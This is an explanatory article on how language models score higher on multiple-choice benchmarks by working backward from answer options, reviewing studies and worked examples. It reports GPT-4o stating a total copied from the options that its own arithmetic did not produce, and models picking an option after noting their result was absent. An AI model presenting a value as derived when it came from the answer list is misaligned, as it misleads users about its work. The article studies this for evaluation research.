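# Answer-option shortcuts: how language models work backward from multiple-choice options

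## What do answer options add to a problem?

An answer-option shortcut is a way of getting a multiple-choice question right by working from the listed answers instead of solving the problem. A student who cannot solve an equation may put each listed value into it and keep the one that fits. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do this too. Developers compare and advertise their models largely by test scores, so it matters how much of a score comes from these shortcuts.

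In terms borrowed from school testing, the question text is the *stem* and the listed answers are the *options*. The option scored as correct is the *key*, and the others are *distractors*. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) credit the format to Frederick J. Kelly, who introduced it in 1916 as a quick and objective replacement for essay grading. Kelly later warned that such tests reduce learning to looking for shortcuts.

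Makers of benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to compare models, adopted the multiple-choice format for much the same reason as Kelly. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) starts its history of these benchmarks with MCTest, a 2013 set of 660 children's stories with four-option questions. Later benchmarks include MMLU, with 15,908 questions on 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, raises the number of options from four to ten.

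Benchmark makers use answer options because they make grading easy. A correct explanation of why the sky is blue can be worded in thousands of ways, and a program that compares strings of characters will miss nearly all of them, but it can easily check whether a model chose the right letter. Free answers are manageable in mathematics, where software can check whether two expressions are equal, and in programming, where it can test the code by running it. In other subjects, benchmark makers long had no easy alternative to multiple choice.

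Testers do not always show the model the list of answer options. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, an October 2026 paper on testing base models (models with no later training as assistants), describes three arrangements. In the cloze arrangement, the prompt contains only the stem, so the model has no options to work from. The tester computes the probability of each answer's text as a continuation. In the ordinary multiple-choice arrangement, the prompt lists the answers with letters, and the tester compares the probabilities of the letters. In the hybrid arrangement, the prompt lists the answers without letters, and the tester scores their full texts.

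Most current models also write text before their final answer. This text is called a *chain of thought*, or trace, and a *reasoning model* is one trained to write a long trace. A long trace lets the model try the options one at a time, so it matters when the options appear. In an *options-shown* test, the model can see the options while it reasons. In an *options-hidden* test, it reasons from the stem first and sees the options only when it must choose. In *free response*, it never sees any options and writes its own answer.

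### From producing an answer to picking one

Chandak and colleagues define the difference formally, with Q as the stem and C as the set of all correct answers to it. In free response, the model receives Q and produces some text R, which is right if it belongs to C. In multiple choice with k options, the model receives Q, one member of C (the key), and k − 1 texts outside C, and it is right if it returns the key. Free response is therefore a generation task, while multiple choice is a discrimination task in which the model has to separate the key from k − 1 other texts.

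Chandak and colleagues compare the difficulty of the two using verification, the task of deciding whether a single proposed answer to Q is correct. Anyone who can verify can also discriminate, by checking the options in turn and returning the one that passes. But a perfect discriminator can't necessarily verify, because it relies on a guarantee that one of the options is correct, and a single proposed answer may be wrong.

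If a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can generate that answer can verify a proposed one by comparing the two. Someone who can only verify answers may have to check an enormous number of candidate texts before finding the correct one. But when many answers are correct, generating one can be easier than verifying one. For example, naming a prime number above 100 is easy if 101 comes to mind, while finding the prime among 119, 127, 133 and 143 takes some division (it is 127). So options do not make every problem easier. They help most when a solution is hard to find and easy to check, as in much of mathematics and science.

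Options can also complete a question that the stem leaves vague. "Which of the following is correct?" has no answer without the list, and many other stems need the options to show what kind of answer is wanted and how specific it should be. When Chandak and colleagues had a model rate whether MMLU-Pro questions could stand alone, about 5,500 of 12,000 passed their threshold. Accuracy may therefore fall when the options are removed because the question has become unclear, as well as because a shortcut is lost. A fair comparison has to use questions that make sense with and without options.

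### An equation with four options

Take the problem: find the real number x for which x³ + x = 68. The options are 2, 3, 4 and 5.

Someone without the options might first notice that the left side grows as x grows, so there is only one real solution. A whole-number solution must be positive and divide 68, which leaves 1, 2, 4, 17, 34 and 68. Of these, 4 works, because 64 + 4 = 68. If no whole number had worked, the general formula for cubic equations would still have given the answer. Here it gives roughly 4.0817 − 0.0817, which is 4.

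Someone with the options can solve x³ + x = 68 without algebra. Substituting 2 gives 10, 3 gives 30, 4 gives 68 and 5 gives 130, so the answer is 4. Substitution saves more work when the equation is harder to solve. Fifth-degree equations such as x⁵ + x = 1028 have no general formula like the quadratic formula, but trying the same four options takes only four substitutions and again gives 4.

Both solvers tried out numbers, but the first got a list of candidates from the equation, while the second got one from the examiner.

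Testing the options is a sound way to answer a question only if one of them is right. If the equation were changed to x³ + x = 70 and the options stayed the same, a solver who substituted all four would get 10, 30, 68 and 130, see that none equals 70, and be able to report that the question is faulty. A solver in more of a hurry might find that 3 gives too little and 5 gives too much, then pick 4 because it is the only option between them. That elimination gives the right answer to the original equation but a wrong one to the new equation, whose solution is about 4.04, and nothing in the working reveals the error. Elimination relies on the assumption that one option is right, so it can miss a faulty list that a complete and exact test would expose.

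### Backward chaining and anchoring

*Forward derivation* means reaching an answer from the stem alone, as the first solver did. *Backward chaining* means starting from a listed answer and looking for steps or checks that would support it. Its simplest form, substitution, is rigorous. In looser forms, a solver settles on a likely option and then searches for an argument that leads to it.

The term is older than language models. In logic programming, it means searching for a proof by starting with the statement to be proved, finding a rule that would yield it, and then trying to prove that rule's conditions. To establish that a shop owes a tax, for example, a program looks for a rule ending in "owes the tax" and checks whether the shop meets the rule's conditions. In *LAMBADA*, Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022) implemented this procedure by prompting a language model. They argue that searching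 forward from the known facts creates too many possible steps, and their backward search found proofs more accurately on hard logic problems. That search succeeds only if it reaches known facts. A solver given a list of options can also assume that one of them is correct, so it may stop looking for support long before it reaches the facts.

"Backward reasoning" can also mean something other than working backward from answer options. In *Fill in the Blank*, Deb, Oza and colleagues (2023) use the term for a task in which models are given a word problem and its answer, but with one number in the problem blanked out, and must find the missing number. This was harder for the models than the ordinary task. GPT-4, a leading model of the time, solved 92.8% of a set of school arithmetic problems in their original form and 38.6% with the blank. One of the paper's remedies was to put a guessed number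 back into the problem, solve it forward and see whether the result matched the known answer. Checking a guess this way was easier for the models than finding the number, and substituting answer options is worthwhile for the same reason.

*Anchoring* is less deliberate. A listed value or wording influences the solver's method, the size of the result or the rounding, even though the solver doesn't test any option. In the example, the solver sees four small whole numbers, expects the answer to be a small whole number, and never considers the cubic formula.

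Psychologists know the term "anchoring" from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune for their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got the number 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) lists recent experiments that found similar effects in models, in tasks including numerical estimation and negotiation. Unlike the arbitrary number on the wheel, a list of answer options normally includes the correct answer, so a pull toward the list will often raise a model's score and is then easy to mistake for skill.

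Neither habit is the same as a bias toward certain letters or positions. Some models choose A more often than they should, regardless of its content. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether the letter or the position was responsible. Shuffling the letters, so that B might label the first or the last option, changed little. Removing the letters reduced the bias notably, and they concluded that the letters were a main cause, while position preferences were irregular across models and tasks. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided D, but the design could not separate avoidance of the letter from avoidance of the last position. More recent work, such as *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), measures sensitivity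 to option order separately from accuracy.

If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, a model that always answers A gets 1/k of the questions right when each has k options, the same as blind guessing. Backward chaining and anchoring depend on the content of the options and can produce much higher scores.

### What a correction for guessing leaves in

Guessing alone earns 25% on a four-option test and 10% on a ten-option test, so raw accuracies from the two are not comparable. The usual repair supposes that a model knows the answers to a share p of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its accuracy A is then p + (1 − p)/k. Solving for p gives the chance-corrected score:

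(A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

When accuracy is corrected for guessing, a score of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. An accuracy of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.60, with four options and about 0.67 with ten. Raman and colleagues use an equivalent formula to put MMLU and MMLU-Pro on one scale.

The correction's weak point is its assumption that the model guesses blindly. Suppose a model can derive the answers to only 40% of the questions, but on the rest it can rule out two of the four options and guess between the other two. Its accuracy is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5, which is again 70%, and its corrected score is again 60%. A third of that score comes from elimination. The correction removes the effect of luck but not of shortcuts, so measuring shortcuts requires a second test without the options.

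How much this matters depends on what a score is for. Raman and colleagues counted multiple choice as 66% of the tasks in Meta's announcement of its Llama 3.1 models and 32% of those in HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks. They also cite a 2023 study of real requests to chatbots, in which 7.2% were multiple choice. Somebody who asks a chatbot about yesterday's news supplies no candidate answers, so *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) separates recognising an answer in a list from recalling it. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) warns that a model can reach a listed result by elimination or by working backward from the options, neither of which is possible when an engineer asks for a pollutant figure without supplying any options.

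Although the multiple-choice format is artificial, Raman and colleagues grant that multiple-choice scores have tended to track performance on real tasks well enough. Some real tasks also come with options. A doctor may choose between two drugs, or a programmer among several proposed repairs, but with no guarantee that any of the options is right.

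## How do models work backward from the options?

A solver can use a list of options to reach an answer by testing each option against the problem, ruling some out, or doing a rough calculation and taking the nearest option. The options can also influence the solver's method before it tests anything. These ways of using the options differ in how much they depend on one option being right.

Some of the most detailed examples from language models come from *STEER-ME* by Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025), a benchmark of microeconomics questions on topics such as consumer demand and profit. A program fills question templates with random numbers, solves each question and adds the options. The team tested 27 models, from the small Llama-2 7B to o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. Three of the team, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, later wrote *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*.

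The team tested models with options shown from the start, with options hidden until the model had written out its reasoning, and in free response. In both multiple-choice conditions, the model had to reply with a single letter after its reasoning, so it could not reason further once it saw the hidden options. For free response, a second model extracted the final answer from the written reasoning. That answer counted as correct if it was within about 2% of the right value and closer to it than to any distractor.

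### Testing each option

In one STEER-ME question, a man who makes leather wallets has 3.3 units of capital. With K units, he can produce 3.97 × K^0.45 wallets tomorrow. Tomorrow's price will be 2.70 with probability 0.24, 2.14 with probability 0.42 or 3.52 with probability 0.34. Adding x units of capital costs x², and he counts tomorrow's revenue at 0.37 of its value. How much capital should he add? The options are 0.44, 0.14, 1.1 and 0.09.

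To derive the answer from the stem, first average the prices: 0.24 × 2.70 + 0.42 × 2.14 + 0.34 × 3.52 = 2.7436. The net profit from adding x is then

0.37 × 2.7436 × 3.97 × (3.3 + x)^0.45 − x²

or about 4.03 × (3.3 + x)^0.45 − x². Profit is highest where a little more capital would bring in exactly as much as it costs. In calculus terms, the derivative is zero there:

1.8135 / (3.3 + x)^0.55 = 2x

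No simple formula solves this equation, but dividing both sides by 2 gives a way to improve a guess. Starting from x = 0, the left side gives 0.470. Putting 0.470 back in gives 0.437, and putting in 0.437 gives 0.439. The answer rounds to 0.44.

A solver who can see the options may skip the calculus and compare the profit at each one. The table also gives the two sides of the equation above, which are the gain and the cost, per unit of capital, of adding slightly more.

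| Capital added | Net profit | Gain per extra unit | Cost per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 6.97 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| 0.14 | 7.01 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| 0.44 | 7.10 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1.1 | 6.64 | 0.80 | 2.20 |

Comparing the profits is enough to pick 0.44 only if the right answer is on the list. If a misprint had turned 0.44 into 0.04, then 0.14 would have the highest profit, and the comparison would not reveal the error. Comparing gain with cost is a stricter test, because the two match only at the best value. With the misprint, no option would pass. Substituting each option into an equation such as x³ + x = 68 is strict in the same way.

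When shown the options, GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general-purpose model of 2024, set the problem up correctly. It averaged the prices, wrote down the formula for net profit, and left out today's price, which the question mentions but which doesn't affect the decision. Then, instead of taking the derivative, it went through the options. For each one it worked out the new amount of capital and the cost, but left production and revenue as unevaluated formulas. It wrote that, after calculating the net profits, it found 0.44 to be the best, but none of the four profits appear in the response.

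GPT-4o clearly treated the question as a choice among four numbers, but its response doesn't show how it chose. The two highest profits differ by little more than 1%, so a rough estimate would not reliably separate them. GPT-4o may have compared the profits without writing the comparison down, or it may have guessed.

Raman and colleagues call this strategy "cheating" (their quotation marks) because it bypasses the economic reasoning they wanted to test, though they add that human test-takers do it too. The term seems a little strong for this question. GPT-4o skipped the calculus, but it set up the profit formula from the stem, and most of the economics lies in that step.

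The team also reports that every correct answer it spot-checked from GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the shortcut. But GPT-4o answered only 33.2% of the profit-maximization questions correctly when shown the options, and guessing would earn 25%. Comparing the profits accurately would have answered every question of this kind, so GPT-4o must usually have failed to do that. By the standard correction for guessing, it solved about 11% of the questions and guessed another 22% correctly, which would make two-thirds of its correct answers lucky guesses. Some of the spot-checked responses may therefore look like option testing but be correct only by chance.

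Only o1-preview did well on these questions. OpenAI did not release its reasoning, so the team could not see whether it tested the options.

### Ruling options out

Another STEER-ME question concerns a bedding company with 820 potential buyers in cities and 384 in suburbs. At a price of P, each city buyer wants 18.1 − 1.51P items and each suburban buyer wants 75.44 − 8.68P. The task is to find total demand at a price of 8.4, and the options are 2779.36, 1832.01, 5411.87 and 5050.03.

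At that price, each city buyer wants 5.416 items and each suburban buyer wants 2.528. Total demand is 820 × 5.416 + 384 × 2.528 = 4441.12 + 970.752 = 5411.872. A solver who has calculated only the city part can rule out 2779.36 and 1832.01, since suburban buyers can only add to 4441.12. This holds even if none of the options is correct. But a solver who accepts an option because the others have been eliminated must assume that the list contains the right answer.

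An algebra example comes from *Asymmetry in student achievement on multiple-choice and constructed-response items* (2017), a study of university students. The task is to factor 64m³ − 125, which means writing it as a product. Factoring takes some searching, while multiplying a product out is routine. The options include:

- (8m − 5)(8m + 25)
- (4m − 5)(16m² − 20m + 25)
- (4m − 5)(4m² + 20m − 25)
- (4m − 5)(16m² + 20m + 25)

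The product with 8m in both brackets has no m³ term. The one containing 4m² gives 16m³ instead of 64m³. The one containing −20m gives −160m², but 64m³ − 125 has no m² term. That leaves the last product, and the student has not had to factor anything or multiply the last product out in full. The actual test had a fifth option, "none of the other options", so a careful student would still have to check the last product.

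On factual questions, a model can sometimes rule out an option because it is false regardless of the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gave models the options without the question, and in one reasoning trace, a model rejected an option because spiders eat insects, not grass.

### Choosing the nearest option

A solver with a rough answer can pick the closest option. This always works if one option is right and the rough answer is off by less than half the distance between that option and its nearest neighbour. Even a very rough answer can be enough. In the wallet question, the neighbours of 0.44 are 0.14 and 1.1, so any result between 0.29 and 0.77 leads to the right letter, even though 0.77 is 75% too high. In the bedding question, any result above about 5,231 leads to the right letter.

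Choosing the option nearest to a rough answer fails when the rough answer comes from a mistaken method and not just loose arithmetic. With options hidden, GPT-4o correctly worked out that the two kinds of buyer want 5.416 and 2.528 items each. It then added these numbers without multiplying by the numbers of buyers, and got a total demand of about 7.944. When it saw the options, it chose 1832.01, which is the nearest to 7.944 but wrong. We can't tell from a one-letter reply why GPT-4o chose it, but the choice fits the nearest-option rule. All four options were more than 200 times larger than 7.944, which was a clear sign of a mistake, but GPT-4o had no room to recheck its reasoning because it had to reply with one letter.

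Raman and colleagues looked at how much this rule contributes to scores on the four topics where seeing the options early made the most difference: profit maximization, adding up consumer demand, spreading spending over time, and producer surplus (what sellers gain from trading). Models almost always scored better with options hidden than in free response, even though they reasoned without options in both cases. In almost every comparison, most of the difference came from questions where a model's own result was wrong but the nearest option was right. Profit maximization seems to be an exception, since the team attributes the difference there mainly to lucky guesses.

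Choosing the option nearest to the free-response answer explains much less of a reasoning model's success when the model can see the options throughout. In their later study, Raman and colleagues examined the questions that reasoning models answered correctly with options shown but incorrectly in free response. This strategy accounted for only about 23% of those successes. The rest must have come from other strategies or from luck.

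### Letting the options shape the working

When the bedding question included its options, GPT-4o did multiply by the numbers of buyers. Raman and colleagues think the options prompted this, since a result like 7.944 does not fit a list of numbers in the thousands. In other demand questions too, models frequently left out the multiplication when the options were hidden but did it when they were shown. The gap between the two conditions on this topic was among the largest in the benchmark.

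If one of the options is right, a solver can infer the answer's rough size from them. But many wrong calculations produce an answer of the right size. For example, a solver could take the plain average of the two individual demands, 3.972, and multiply it by all 1,204 buyers. That gives about 4,782, and the nearest option is 5050.03. This option is wrong because the plain average ignores that there are more than twice as many city buyers as suburban ones.

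A solver can also learn from the form of the options. If every option is a fraction, the solver doesn't need to convert to decimals, and if every option is a formula containing P, the solver should leave P as an unknown. Using these clues is often harmless, because the stem doesn't make clear what form the answer should take.

The end of GPT-4o's response to the bedding question shows a smaller influence from the options. The model calculated 384 × 2.528 as 970.88 instead of 970.752, then added 4441.12 and wrote a total of 5412. In the next sentence it gave the total demand as "approximately 5411.87". That number does not follow from its working and almost certainly came from the list of options. The error was tiny and the model chose the right letter, but someone who read only the last line would think the calculation had produced the listed value exactly.

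Raman and colleagues have one more piece of evidence that large options affect the working. When they sorted the demand questions by the number of digits in the right answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy with options shown was 38% for five-digit answers and 72% for six-digit answers. They suggest that large numbers lead models to reason more carefully about adding up demand. This is plausible, but the five-digit and six-digit answers belong to different questions, whose stems also contain different numbers. Longer answers may go with more buyers, and a large number of buyers in the stem might itself prompt a model to multiply. A better test would change the options and leave the stem alone.

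In their later study, Raman and colleagues call testing the options "plug-and-chug" and being influenced by them "contextual anchoring." The bedding question shows why the two are hard to separate using scores. GPT-4o's response with the options shown reads almost entirely like forward derivation. Only comparing it with the response GPT-4o gave when the options were hidden suggests that the options influenced it, and a single pair of responses could also differ by chance.

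### Seeing the options early or late

On profit-maximization questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 33.2% with the options shown to 27.1% with them hidden, only about 2 points above guessing. In free response, no model got more than 10% of these questions right, although the team did not test o1-preview that way. Accuracy also fell when they replaced the right option with "No other option is correct".

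Part of the 6-point fall may come from errors in matching a result to an option, rather than from losing the shortcut. With options hidden, a model has to do this matching in a single step. On producer surplus, GPT-4o did better in free response than with options hidden. When it reached the right result and then chose a wrong option, that option was at least 10% away from the right one in 78% of cases, so most of these errors probably didn't happen because the options were too close to tell apart. A model's score with options hidden can therefore understate how often it worked out the right result.

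On the demand questions, most of the benefit came from having the options available during the reasoning. Showing them afterward helped very little, because a model that leaves out the multiplication by the number of buyers gets a result far from every option and can no longer change its method.

The team could not run the options-hidden condition on o1-preview. That model always reasons before it answers, so it would have started reasoning again once it saw the options. The same problem arises with any model whose reasoning can't be switched off.

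### Traces from newer reasoning models

The transcripts described so far come from a 2024 model. Similar work on newer models is harder to find, but one paper suggests that options can make their reasoning worse. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. It removed the options from a benchmark called HiToM, so that models had to answer directly. Reasoning models improved substantially, while the score of Qwen3-8B, a smaller model that was not reasoning, fell from 0.557 to 0.510.

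The researchers also compared two traces from the same model on the same question. The model worked through the question in order when it had no options, but when given options it jumped between them, looked for superficial support for each, and answered incorrectly. They conclude that the options cut the deduction short and led the model to rely on shallow overlaps.

STEER-ME found the opposite, possibly because its questions are of a different kind. In the wallet question, a formula scores each option, so testing an option is much easier than solving the problem. No such formula exists for what one person thinks another believes. The only reliable way to test an option is to follow who knows what, and doing that already gives the model the answer. Looking for support for each option instead takes effort and may turn up something that seems to favour a wrong one.

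The two papers also chose their traces differently. Raman and colleagues spot-checked correct answers, where a shortcut had worked or at least done no harm, while the HiToM researchers examined failures. Neither sample can show how often models work backward across all their answers, or how often doing so helps them.

*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure* (2026) uses a method that could show more precisely when the options matter. AI agents answer questions about videos over many steps without seeing any options. The researchers then rewind a run to the halfway point or the last step, reveal the options and let the agent continue. Options that help only when revealed halfway are probably guiding the agent's search, while options that help just as much at the end are mainly helping it choose. To score agents that never saw the options, the researchers match their free answers to the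 options afterwards.

### Do people work backward too?

Teachers and test designers use *test-wiseness* to mean skill at using a test's format to score higher than one's knowledge alone would allow. Working backward from the options is a standard example. But Katz, Friedman and colleagues (1996) found in *Differences in Strategies Used to Solve Stem-Equivalent … Items* that people also work backward when they have no options.

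In one study, 55 high-school students thought aloud while solving mathematics problems from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each student got ten problems with answer options and ten without. The two sets had the same structure but different stories, so that students would not notice they were solving the same problem twice. In one problem, 70 theatre tickets cost $50 in total, with adult tickets at $1 and children's tickets at 50 cents, and the student must find the number of children's tickets.

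The traditional method is to write two equations and solve them. A student can also try numbers. With 30 children's tickets the total would be $55, which is too much, and with 40 it would be $50, so the answer is 40.

The researchers expected students to use methods like this mainly when they had options. But on three pairs of problems that were about equally hard in both formats, students estimated or tried out numbers in 35% of their solutions with options and 30% of those without. These attempts were about equally successful, with roughly three-quarters reaching the right answer with options and 71% without. So a trace in which a model tries out numbers is not, on its own, evidence of an answer-option shortcut, because the numbers may not have come from the options.

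On three other pairs, the options mattered more. Students used these methods in 30% of solutions with options and 19% without, and the methods worked 53% of the time with options but only 19% without. Much of the difference came from a geometry problem that many students solved by estimating from the figure. Their estimates were often close enough to pick the nearest option, but rarely accurate enough to give as the answer when there were no options.

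Options also helped students notice their mistakes. Students who started with the free-response problems gave 43 wrong answers on these three pairs, and 22 of those were not among the options in the multiple-choice version. A student who got one of these results with the options in view would have known to try again. Students may also have learned from this, since those who had already done the multiple-choice versions got about 60% of the free-response problems right, compared with 40% for those who did the free-response problems first.

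If the right answer is among the options, a result that doesn't match any of them must be wrong. A matching result may still be wrong, particularly if the test's designers chose distractors to match common mistakes. Checking the options could have exposed the mistake in GPT-4o's result of 7.944, if GPT-4o had been free to reconsider.

Answer options might expose other mistakes that models make. In one group of STEER-ME questions, the task was to find the cheapest way to reach a given level of satisfaction. In about half of its wrong answers, GPT-4o instead solved a more familiar textbook problem, finding the most satisfaction that a fixed budget could buy. If the answer to that problem were missing from the options, checking the result against them would show that it was wrong, but not where the mistake was.

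A few years later, Katz and two of his co-authors returned to the SAT problems in *Effects of Response Format on Difficulty of SAT-Mathematics Items: It's Not the Strategy* (Katz, Bennett and Berger, 2000). They concluded that students' choice of strategy did not explain why options made some problems easier, and put more weight on how students understood the wording of the question.

Algebra may be different because many of its operations are easier in one direction than the other. The 2017 study that used the factoring problem gave 116 students matched questions with and without options. Some questions required the easy direction, such as multiplying out brackets, and others the hard direction, such as factoring. The researchers hypothesized that students would answer the hard questions by applying the easy operation to each option. Options raised scores from 69.1% to 77.5% on the easy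 questions and from 60.4% to 73.8% on the hard ones.

Guessing helps more on hard tasks because students have more questions to guess on, but it cannot account for the whole difference. If students had guessed blindly among the five options whenever they would otherwise have failed, their scores would have risen by about 6 points on the easy tasks and 8 on the hard ones. The actual gains were about 8 and 13. The excess over guessing is larger on the hard tasks, as one would expect if students were multiplying the options out, although the researchers inferred this from the scores and did not watch the students work.

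A higher score with options does not prove that anyone worked backward. Trnavac and Luzanin (2026) gave 12 geometry problems to 486 seventh- and eighth-grade pupils. The pupils did significantly better with options, partly because they could guess. But the researchers observed that most pupils solved the problems directly, and few worked backward even where the options made it possible.

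## How much higher do models score when they see the options?

Removing the options from a test usually lowers scores, partly because models can no longer pick the right answer by luck. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), eleven models averaged 66% on a selection of GPQA questions with the options and 51% without them. A model that knew 51% of the answers and guessed blindly among four options on the rest would score about 63%. Shortcuts and any other benefits of seeing the options would then account for only about 3 of the 15 points.

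Raman and colleagues build this allowance for guessing into a measure they call exploitation. "Option gain" is a more neutral name, since a model can score higher with options without exploiting them. If A_MC is accuracy with the options shown, A_FT is accuracy in free response and k is the number of options, the option gain is

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

For example, a model that scores 90% with four options and 60% in free response has an option gain of (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20.

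E is A_MC minus the score a model would get if it guessed on every question it failed in free response. That score is A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k, which equals 1/k + A_FT × (k − 1)/k. In the example, guessing raises the free-response score from 60% to 70%, so the option gain is the 20 points between 70% and 90%.

Because no score can exceed 100%, the option gain can't exceed (1 − A_FT) × (k − 1)/k. With four options, the limit is 30 points for a model that scores 60% in free response but only 7.5 points for one that scores 90%. A very strong model may therefore show a small gain just because its limit is low.

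### Twenty-seven models, with and without options

Raman and colleagues' study, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks. The models range from small ones, such as a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to OpenAI's o3. To compare formats on the same questions, the researchers removed the options from benchmarks that have them, such as MMLU, and generated distractors for those that don't, such as the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K.

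They presented the questions in five ways. In two, the model reasoned before answering, either in free response or with the options shown. In the other three, it first reasoned from the stem alone and then saw the options. In one of these, it had to choose immediately by giving a letter as a single token. In another, it could reason again before choosing. In the last, it could also reason again, but they sometimes replaced the correct option with a "none correct" placeholder.

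Models with more than about 50 billion parameters tended to have large option gains when they could reason while seeing the options. Most of the leading open reasoning models had a larger gain than any non-reasoning model. When models did all their reasoning before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their free-response performance.

The researchers then checked whether the gain depended on seeing the options early. A model might work out the right answer but choose the wrong letter, so they counted a question as correct if the model got it right either with the options hidden or in free response. Even with these two chances, the three largest non-reasoning models scored lower than they did on a single attempt with the options shown.

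The researchers could run this test on the Qwen3 family of reasoning models because they could switch off its reasoning for the second stage. Seeing the options early helped these models even more than it helped the large non-reasoning models.

The nearest-option rule accounts for only about 23% of reasoning models' extra successes with options, but over 80% for two small models, Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters. Seeing the options therefore helped these Gemma models mostly by correcting their near misses. The share was also low for two non-reasoning Llama 3 models, at 26% for the one with 8 billion parameters and 24% for the one with 70 billion.

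Raman and colleagues also found that the wrong option a model chooses often misrepresents the mistake it made. In the bedding question, for example, nobody could tell from GPT-4o's choice of 1832.01 that it had forgotten to multiply by the number of buyers. Diagnosing a model's errors from the wrong options it picks is therefore risky.

### Gaps without shortcuts

A model can show an option gain even if it never uses the options except to guess. Suppose it knows a share p of the answers, but free-response grading accepts only a share g of the answers it knows, because some stems are vague or the grader is too strict. Its free-response accuracy is then pg, while its accuracy with options is p + (1 − p)/k. Putting these into the formula gives

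E = p(1 − g)(k − 1)/k

If there are four options and g is 0.7, a model that knows every answer has an option gain of 22.5 points, and a model that knows half of them has a gain of about 11 points. The better model appears to rely more on shortcuts, even though neither model used any. Free-response scores cannot exceed 70% here, while multiple-choice scores can rise above that.

Large option gains in large models are therefore weak evidence on their own. Comparing scores with the options shown and hidden is more convincing, because the model answers with a letter in both conditions, so a strict grader of free answers can't cause the difference. But the difference doesn't prove that the model tested the options, because seeing them early can also help it work on the right problem when the question is vague.

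Raman and colleagues tried to remove vague questions. For MMLU, a program filtered out stems with phrases such as "which of the following", stems that ended mid-sentence, and questions with duplicate options. But a filter based on wording would let through "What is a cause of inflation?", which has many good answers.

Their rule for grading numbers rounds the key to as many decimal places as the model's answer has, then requires an exact match. For the wallet question, where the key is 0.44, the rule would accept 0.4 and reject 0.439, although 0.439 is closer to the true optimum than the key is. Because the rule can accept rough answers and reject precise ones, it could make the measured option gain either too large or too small.

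Filtering can widen the gap in another way. The researchers needed answers that a program could check, which favours numbers and formulas. A model can often test such options by substitution, so seeing the options may raise scores more on these questions than on a benchmark as a whole.

Using a model as the grader allows a wider range of questions, but *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) cites work showing that such graders can be biased and inconsistent. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on combinations of media, two graders agreed on 96.6% of free answers. On clean inputs, the two Qwen models in that test scored about 90% with options and 66% without them.

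The gap was wider when the researchers corrupted the inputs so badly that the right response was to decline to answer. The models declined in 57–72% of cases with options, one of which was to abstain, and in 8–22% of cases without. The abstain option showed that declining was allowed. Without it, the models had to think of declining themselves, which a tester could fairly count as part of the skill.

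A model may also recognise an answer it could not have recalled. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) studied pruning, which deletes some of a model's parameters so that it takes fewer resources to run. Pruned models lost 0.21 of the accuracy they could lose when they had to write an answer unaided, 0.10 when they wrote one with the options in view, and 0.05 on multiple choice. Pruning lowered accuracy by about as much when the distractors were spelled more like the right answer (from 85.0% to 82.1%) as it did with the standard distractors (from 90.0% to 86.8%). Pruned models seem to keep some ability to recognise answers they can no longer produce, which would create an option gain without any backward chaining.

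### A test of the other explanations

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* checked several of these explanations on 670 calculation problems in atmospheric science. Models either chose among four options or wrote a program to compute the answer without seeing the options. The table uses the loosest grading, which accepted any result within 20% of the right value. The last two columns apply the option-gain formula to the study's accuracies.

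| Model | Options shown | No options | No options, plus guessing | Option gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 45.8% | 59.4% | 29 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro (reasoning) | 94.5% | 61.9% | 71.4% | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 88.5% | 55.7% | 66.8% | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3% | 29.6% | 47.2% | 16 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.0% | 21.9% | 41.4% | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 53.0% | 64.8% | 15 |

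The study reports larger gaps, of 20 to 39 points, because it applies the standard correction for guessing to the multiple-choice score before subtracting. With four options, this makes every gap a third larger than the option gain.

Strict numerical grading explains very little of the gap between scores with and without options. Loosening the tolerance from 5% to 20% raised Gemini's score without options only from 60.0% to 61.9%. Faulty answer keys, which the researchers found in 19 of the 67 templates behind the problems, matter more. Dropping those templates raised scores without options by 6 to 18 points, but scores with options by only 2 to 6. Models had often chosen the keyed answer even when it was wrong. Without the faulty templates, the gap on the study's scale was 12 to 27 points, which is an option gain of 9 to 20.

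Some of the increase comes from models picking the option nearest to a wrong result. When a model's program gave an answer that was far off, its multiple-choice response often contained the same wrong value, and the model then picked the option closest to it. In the clearest cases, the model wrote that its result was not on the list and chose an option anyway.

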